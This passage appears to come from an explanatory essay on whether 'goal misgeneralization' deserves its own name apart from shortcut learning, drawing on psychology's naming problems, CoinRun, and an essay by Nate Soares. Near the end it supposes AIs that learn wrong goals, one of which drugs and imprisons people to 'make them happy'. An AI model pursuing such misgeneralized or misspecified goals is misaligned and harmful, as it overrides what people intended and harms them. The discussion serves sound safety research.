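The most obvious drawback of a separate term would be a split literature, in which one group of researchers repeats what another already knows. In psychology, Hartman lists separate questionnaires for job satisfaction, work engagement, work passion and love of one's job, many of whose items are strikingly similar. He argues that this is partly because academic incentives favour novelty, while researchers face little pressure to show that a new label improves on the old ones. Giving different tests the same name also causes problems. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* counts 19 different tests called "theory of planned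 behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale", and treats both kinds of misleading label as a well-documented threat to the validity of research.

Research on wrong goals and research on shortcuts show little sign of such a deep split. Langosco and colleagues cite the 2020 survey of shortcut learning when they explain which proxies agents tend to learn, and they describe both failures as "a form of competent misgeneralization". The mentor experiments used an existing method for detecting unfamiliar data, and Brown and Young compared their agents' preference for shape with earlier findings about classifiers. Researchers in both areas recommend more varied training data, but this remedy is so obvious that their agreement isn't evidence that either group wasted effort rediscovering it.

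There is better evidence of confusion about what the term means. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined goal misgeneralisation as a system correctly following an objective in training but applying it in unintended ways elsewhere. That suggests the system has the right objective and misapplies it, whereas the CoinRun agent probably never had the objective of getting the coin. The 2026 edition described a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. Taken alone, that description would fit the wolf classifier. Neither version matches the definitions in the 2022 papers, and this kind of mismatch can lead to a jingle fallacy.

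Hartman warns that a campaign against redundant names may also suppress real distinctions, and his example of employees' commitment shows how hard it can be to judge which names are redundant. Emotional attachment to an employer and a sense of obligation to stay have a correlation of about 0.63, so they share about 40% of their variation (0.63² ≈ 0.40). Both are much less closely related to staying because one would lose a lot by leaving. A single measure of "commitment" would hide the employees who stay only for that reason, but whether attachment and obligation need separate names is debatable.

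AI researchers could make a similar comparison by training many agents in different ways and measuring how much each relies on misleading visual features and how often it competently goes to the wrong place. A second name would add little if the two measures always rose and fell together, but if some training methods improved only one of them, researchers would have a reason unrelated to danger for keeping both names.

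### Objections to the word "misgeneralization"

Even people who want a separate concept may dislike its name. Training data don't single out one natural, correct way to generalize, but "misgeneralization" seems to imply that there is one and that the system missed it. In mazes where every door is red, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" both fit the data, and the first is correct only because people meant doors. Readers who think one generalization is naturally correct may expect better learning methods to find it by default, and so see wrong goals as a temporary defect.

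One participant raised this objection in a discussion of *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The participant suggested "malgeneralization" for an outcome that someone didn't like, but worried that people would take it to mean "malicious generalization". Another replied that programmers often say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they intended. Specialists probably understand "misgeneralization" this way. Geirhos and colleagues' phrase about generalising in "the intended direction" might be clearer to other readers because it makes the standard explicit.

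Soares also complained that the word lumps together two different problems. He imagines two AIs that make people happy during training by telling jokes and buying flowers. One cares about a distorted concept of happiness and, once it is powerful enough, locks people in cells and drugs them. The other cares about a mixture of things, such as energy and memory, that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. It never pursued happiness, so it has not generalised that goal wrongly.

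Soares thinks that the two problems need different solutions. Developers would need to convey a concept that stays accurate in extreme situations to the AI with the distorted concept. They would need to make the AI with the mixture of goals care about one particular concept. He worries that people who confuse the problems will dismiss both by arguing that a smarter AI would know what "happiness" means. He agrees that it probably would, but says that knowing what people mean is different from caring about it.

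Another participant doubted that the distinction was useful, since both AIs have acquired the wrong goal. One of the researchers behind the CoinRun paper defended it, but classified only the AI with the mixture of goals as goal misgeneralization. If designers reward an AI for making people happy and it does so by drugging them, it is still doing well by its training objective, so the researcher classified that case as misspecification. Both would be catastrophic, so the classification did not depend on the amount of harm.
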